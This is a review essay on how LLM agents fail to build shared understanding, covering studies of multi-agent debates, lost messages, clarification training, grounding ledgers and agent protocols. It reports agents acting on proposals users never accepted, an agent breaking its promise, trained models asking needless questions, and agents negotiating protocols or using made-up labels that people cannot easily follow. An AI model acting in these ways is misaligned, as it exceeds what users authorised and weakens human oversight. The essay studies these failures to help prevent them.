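Two studies from October 2026 examine communication more directly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question over two or more rounds and ended with the wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9 percent of these debates and reached a faulty consensus in 83.4 percent. The first figure is almost inevitable, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has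 by definition not recovered.

Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of these, 91.2 percent also contained at least one error, and mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. But the agents then agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent and 8 percent. This resembles the anchoring in the negotiation game, where agents also settled on something tolerable and stopped looking. Discussion still helped overall, turning a wrong initial majority into a right answer in 20.7 percent of debates and a right majority into a wrong answer in 3.6 percent. The agents ran on open models, some very small, and had no joint plan to carry out.

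Agents can also fail to act on a message because part of it never arrived. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately dropped, delayed, cut or altered messages between agents working on web, office and coding tasks. Of 15,882 runs with such a fault, 80.2 percent failed. The experiment didn't measure how often faults occur in practice, but it showed that agents often failed to notice them. When part of a message was missing, 76.2 percent of the resulting failures produced no immediate sign of trouble. In one run, an agent whose job was to check the evidence accepted a message that lacked three required items.

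The layout of the system mattered more than the model. When a second copy of the evidence went straight to the agent making the decision, 53.0 percent of the runs with faults succeeded, compared with about 3 percent in the other two layouts. Switching to this layout made 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failed runs succeed. Switching to another model did so for at most 4.5 percent, because even a better model can't use evidence it never received. In the negotiation game and CooperBench, the messages arrived intact, so the agents had the information they needed but didn't use it.

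### Human pairs and newer models

Splitting a job is hard, which may be why two agents do worse than one, but pairs of people can manage it. In the version of CooperBench presented in October, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved 3 out of 10. They had not yet tested people when they published the first version in January 2026.

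They also looked at just the tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these as a pair, so weak coding can't be the whole explanation either. The October version adds another cause. Agents had trouble coordinating as they worked through version control, the software programmers use to track and combine changes.

The agents' 3 out of 10 is close to GPT-5's 28 percent in January, so it may not be a good guide to models released since. Yao and colleagues have one result for a newer model, Qwen 3.6 Plus. Two copies of it reached the best joint result in 79.2 percent of rounds when their goals were compatible, compared with 43.8 percent for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Plus and Flash are different product lines, so the improvement may have little to do with the newer version. MiniMax M2.7, which they also added, did so in only 35.8 percent of rounds.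 They did not test any developer's flagship model, or pairs of people.

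## What helps AI agents build and keep shared understanding?

Telling agents to ask and check helps only partly, and many agents don't act on information they already have. Researchers have tried four other remedies:

| Remedy | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on whole conversations | The model learns which questions pay off several turns later | Many simulated conversations or worked solutions |
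| A record of what was established | The agent can check what its partner accepted before it acts | Keeping the record accurate, and more requests for confirmation |
| Separate questions to each participant | Different answers expose a disagreement that nobody voiced | Everyone's time |
| A fixed message format | The agents settle in advance what a message can contain | Designing the format, and the cases its designers didn't foresee |

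### Rewarding more than the next reply

Preference training, which usually rewards one reply at a time, gives a model little reason to ask questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for how the conversation turns out. The model writes a reply, and a second model playing the user continues the conversation with it for a few turns. The reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

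S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures how well the final result matches a reference solution. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. J is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another reply first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that considers only the reply itself prefers the code, but one that also considers the next two or three turns prefers the question, because it leads to a correct program.

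Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in this way:

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving a mathematics problem | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported average improvement over the model that was only told to ask questions is 18.5 percent in relative terms, with absolute gains between 1.8 and 4 points. The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three versions. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent, and people finished 10.4 percent sooner than with the original model. People took longest with the version told to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

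Wu and colleagues also took a version trained only on coding and asked it questions about short passages. Some of the questions were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the original model, but also on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. It had learned something about when to ask, but it also asked many unnecessary questions.

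A reward for the whole conversation doesn't show which turns earned it. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a second model, the critic, to score each turn using the reference solution, which the agent never sees. If the reference program rounds prices down, for example, the critic can give a high score to a question about rounding.

The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which ended better. It adjusts its scores so that the turns in the better conversation have the higher total. The score of a turn with L tokens is

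A = (1/L) Σ log(π / π₀)

where π is the probability the critic gives each token, knowing the solution, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The agent then writes 16 possible next turns at each point in a conversation, and learns to prefer those the critic ranks in the top half.

In the main test, the agent had up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated person wanted from a short program, and the program it wrote then had to pass ten hidden tests. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 6.9 percent of the time without conversation and 22.4 percent with it. Training that compared only whole conversations raised this to 34.4 percent, and SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4 percent, the same as GPT-4o without training for the task. When SWEET-RL's critic lacked the solution, the success rate was only 31.2 percent. The method therefore suits tasks with a known answer better than open-ended work.

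In both studies, the simulated user had a definite goal and answered when asked. But the junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study of requests sometimes added what they needed only after a first report, and CooperBench agents left each other's questions unanswered. *Compositional RL* (2026) comes closer to the CooperBench situation by training a model on the outcome of live collaboration with other models.

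Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, train a mediator instead. Their model interrupts a group when its members hold contradictory beliefs that bear on the task, and prompts them to look at the evidence again without giving them the answer. Its reward involves no simulated future. GPT-4o described conflicts in group conversations, wrote possible interruptions and scored them, which produced pairs of a better and a worse one. Training then minimises

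(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

ΔR measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better interruption when it has both the dialogue and a description of the conflict. ΔR′ measures the same shift when it has only the dialogue, as it will in use. The loss is zero when the two shifts add up to 1/β, so training pushes the model towards a fixed margin between the better and worse interruptions.

GPT-4o rated this model's interruptions above those of a baseline in 75.7 percent of cases from a card puzzle, compared with 70.8 percent for the best rival method. On transcripts of real groups weighing blocks, the figures were 90.9 and 89.0 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4o had also produced the training examples, and no group heard the interruptions. The results show that the model learned to write interruptions that GPT-4o rates highly, but not that these would help group members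 understand each other better. Nath and colleagues warn that too many interruptions could bring a collaboration to a halt.

### Remembering what the other person accepted

A conversation is of little use later if an agent remembers what was said but not what the user and agent agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with assistants that keep a memory between sessions. In its main example, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without consulting the user, who either accepts or moves on to something else. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer. If the user moved on, the assistant should ask, because the user may have understood the offer without agreeing to it.

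Chen and colleagues wrote 160 such scenarios and spread them through histories of 18 sessions. An agent got credit for a pair only if it acted when the user had accepted and asked when the user hadn't. Four recent models, each tested with four memory systems, got between 0 and 23 percent of pairs right. They did no better with the full history, getting 3 to 14 percent right, so lost information can't be the only problem. The evidence was available for 71 percent of the errors they made with the full history.

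The models did much better when someone had already worked out whether the user accepted, as these results for a DeepSeek model show:

| What the model was given | Pairs right without step-by-step reasoning | Pairs right with it |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 6% | 16% |
| The assistant's proposals only | 4% | 7% |
| The proposals, and whether the user accepted each | 43% | 73% |

Memory can also harm shared understanding. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept unaccepted proposals, they recorded 86 to 100 percent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. An agent that later reads such a record has good reason to act on it.

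Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, keeps a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the other side accepted it, where it applies and which words in the dialogue support the entry. Before the agent does anything consequential, the system uses fixed rules to check the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation. With the full history, this raised the DeepSeek model's score from 6 to 56 percent of pairs and a Qwen model's from 13 to 49 percent. With one of the memory systems, unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek and from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen.

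It isn't clear how much of this is due to the ledger. When Chen and colleagues removed the ledger but kept the rules and the access to the dialogue, the DeepSeek model did worse with the memory system they tested, but the Qwen model did not do significantly worse. The benchmark also relies on clear acceptance, whereas in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41.3 percent of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24.3 percent. Agents responded in much the same way whether users had accepted a proposal implicitly or not taken it up. An agent that demanded an explicit "yes" would avoid unauthorised actions, but would keep asking about things its user considers settled.

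The study concerns a user and an agent, and two agents might need something different. A ledger would at least address the case where an agent offered its partner two units of wood and then ordered all ten, but it would not stop an agent from knowingly breaking its promise.

### What form should the record take?

A ledger entry also has to preserve what the agreement was about. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, tested this with 400 questions about the Meetup and Spot the Difference dialogues. A typical question asks the colour of the sofa in the room in front of the bathroom, when the players have mentioned several sofas. They compared these ways of storing a dialogue, using Llama 3.1 8B to answer:

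| What the model could consult | Correct on Meetup | Correct on Spot the Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 34% | 31% |
| A summary | 24% | 18% |
| The three most relevant passages, found by matching words | 21% | 5% |
| The three most relevant passages, found by similarity of meaning | 15% | 3% |
| A structured list of things, their relations, who mentioned them and when | 31% | 17% |

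(The figures are averages over four kinds of question.)

Retrieving passages worked poorly because the relation that identifies a thing may come from a different part of the conversation. The structured list preserves such relations, but in Spot the Difference it often merged the two players' pictures into one. This is a serious fault in a record of common ground, because the players' task is to find the differences between their pictures.

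The model was already small and old when the study appeared, and it answered only about a third of the questions correctly with nothing removed. Adding worked examples and advice on keeping the speakers distinct raised this to about half. Reinforcement learning on invented dialogues did only slightly better, so training was not needed for much of the gain.

Mohapatra and colleagues also tried to train the model to write better records, rewarding it when a later step used them to answer correctly. Accuracy fell, and it fell almost to zero when the model could choose any format. The reward didn't reliably reflect a record's quality, because later steps sometimes guessed correctly despite a bad record or misused a good one. SWEET-RL's critic addresses this difficulty by scoring each step separately. For now, a structure designed by people seems a better starting point than one the model invents.

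### Exposing agreement that is only apparent

A ledger would correctly record that both people on the Map Task had accepted "a vast meadow". In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for cases like this after a conversation ends. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means the old version for the programming language Lua, but the engineer studies modern PyTorch.

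Liu and colleagues have a model read the transcript and the participants' job descriptions and write a few multiple-choice questions, such as which version the engineer should learn. Each participant answers alone. If they choose different options, they disagree, and no model has to judge whether their words amount to a disagreement. Asking them directly whether they agree wouldn't help, since both think they do. Tom applied the same principle when he asked "The one by the sink?", but here a third party asks both people at once.

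To measure accuracy, they invented 300 test dialogues with disagreements planted in them and had models play the participants. They scored each question writer by F1, counting a question as correct if it exposed a planted disagreement:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked to list hidden disagreements | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4, writing multiple-choice questions | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, writing questions | 28.0% |
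| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.4, also given each participant's private goals, assumptions and thoughts | 84.4% |

The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to be statistically reliable. The last row shows that missing information holds the models back more than weak reasoning does. They are in much the same position as the overhearers in the tangram experiment.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. The trained model's questions exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4's questions. This is the most direct evidence so far on misunderstandings that leave no trace in a conversation. The counts may be too high, because a multiple-choice question makes people choose an answer even if they had never thought about the matter,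 and different answers then look like an existing disagreement. They may also be too low, because the trained model's questions exposed only 53 percent of the disagreements that the three question writers found between them, and there may have been others that none of them found.

The method also helped agents. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents solved 24.6 percent of HiddenBench tasks after ordinary discussion and 35.4 percent when the trained model's questions prompted further discussion. Asking the agents to reconsider whether they disagreed led to even more discussion but raised the score only to 26.2 percent, so the content of the questions mattered more than the additional talk. The gain was smaller on a set of difficult programming tasks, from 21.6 to 25.0 percent. GPT-5.4 teams gained 7.6 points on HiddenBench and 2.7 on programming, so stronger agents still had trouble with shared understanding.

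### A shared format and an unshared meaning

Long before language models existed, software designers standardised the messages that programs exchange. In the early 1990s, researchers developed KQML, a language in which every message declares its type, such as "ask" or "tell". *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) describes these types as expressing an attitude to the content. KQML's successor was the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which made the language's message structure a standard (FIPA, 2002).

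A message in this style might look like this, with a request that Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, use to illustrate the problem:

| Field | Value | What the receiver can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | request | The sender wants it to do something |
| Sender | travel-agent | Whom to answer |
| Receiver | booking-agent | The message is meant for it |
| Language | English | How to read the content |
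| Ontology | travel-bookings | Which vocabulary applies |
| Content | Book a flight to Springfield | A destination, but not whether it is in Illinois or Massachusetts |

The first row specifies the type of message, so nobody could mistake the message for a suggestion. But the format doesn't settle the last row. The language has a "not-understood" reply, which, according to Hritcu's software documentation, an agent can send if it doesn't recognise a field or can't process its value. However, a booking agent that assumes Illinois recognises everything, so it has no reason to send one.

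The older languages tried to solve this with ontologies, which are shared vocabularies with formal definitions. Yuan and colleagues report that these took a lot of work to maintain and failed in open-ended settings. Current protocols mostly leave interpretation to the language model. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) of 2025. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives an A2A-style example in which the receiver can parse a request to book a flight to New York, but nothing checks that both agents mean the same thing by "New York" or by booking.

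Of the 18 protocols that Yuan and colleagues compared, 12 fully specify the structure of messages, and only three, including A2A, explicitly support clarification. A2A's rating is uncertain, because Yuan and colleagues also write that it doesn't specify how agents should negotiate meaning. They don't credit MCP with supporting clarification, although *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists "elicitation", a way for a tool to request more information, among MCP's features. Even when a protocol lets agents ask questions, they still have to recognize when they need to ask one.

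### When to specify and when to talk

A fixed format is a form of static grounding, because the agents settle what they share before they start. Suppose that agreeing on a format costs F, each formatted message costs s, and conveying the same thing in conversation costs d. The format is cheaper when the number of messages exceeds

F / (d − s)

If agreeing on a message format costs 40 units, and each message then costs 1 unit instead of 5, the agents recover the setup cost after ten messages. Agents that exchange thousands of similar requests should therefore use a format, while agents that meet once should probably use ordinary language. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) presents Agora, which lets agents do both. In a demonstration with 100 agents, mixing structured messages with ordinary language cost a fifth as much as using ordinary language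 alone.

The calculation assumes that a formatted message is as likely to be right as an unformatted one. If the format required a state, the booking agent wouldn't have to work out which Springfield was meant. But if the travel agent doesn't know which one its user meant, it has to ask or guess, and the booking agent would receive a wrong guess as a precise instruction. The required field therefore helps only if the travel agent asks the user first.

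Formats also cover only what their designers foresaw. A field for the default could have prevented the two agents' disagreement about whether "CA" and "ca" should count as one city, but somebody would have had to realise that the default mattered. People also check even very rigid messages. Callers to directory enquiries, for example, repeated telephone numbers back.

### Agreements that people can follow

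According to *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025), Agora's agents can also negotiate, adapt and create their own protocols without human intervention. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) found in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* that two of the nine protocols they examined let agents settle the structure of messages as they go. This raises the concern that agents that coordinate better may reach agreements that people find harder to follow.

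These sources show that agents can make such agreements, but they don't show that people have lost track of them. Agora's protocol descriptions are in plain text, so a person could read them. The concern that people will lose track rests more on indirect evidence. Short shared names can emerge when training rewards brevity, and Jiang and colleagues found agents using made-up labels in their reports to people. A person who reads a log of two agents' messages is also an overhearer, and can't interrupt the agents to ask what a term means.

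When a system stores a dialogue as lists of numbers inside a neural network, it is difficult to verify what the system has understood, according to Mohapatra and colleagues. A written ledger is easier to check, particularly if each entry quotes the words that support it. But a readable record can still be wrong. The memories in Hermes and OpenJarvis were easy to read, yet they included clear statements of things the user had never agreed to.

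Liu and colleagues recommend showing everyone in a conversation the questions their method generates and the answers. The person responsible for a team of agents could answer the questions too. If the agents chose a different option, that person would know before the work began that the agents had agreed on something else.
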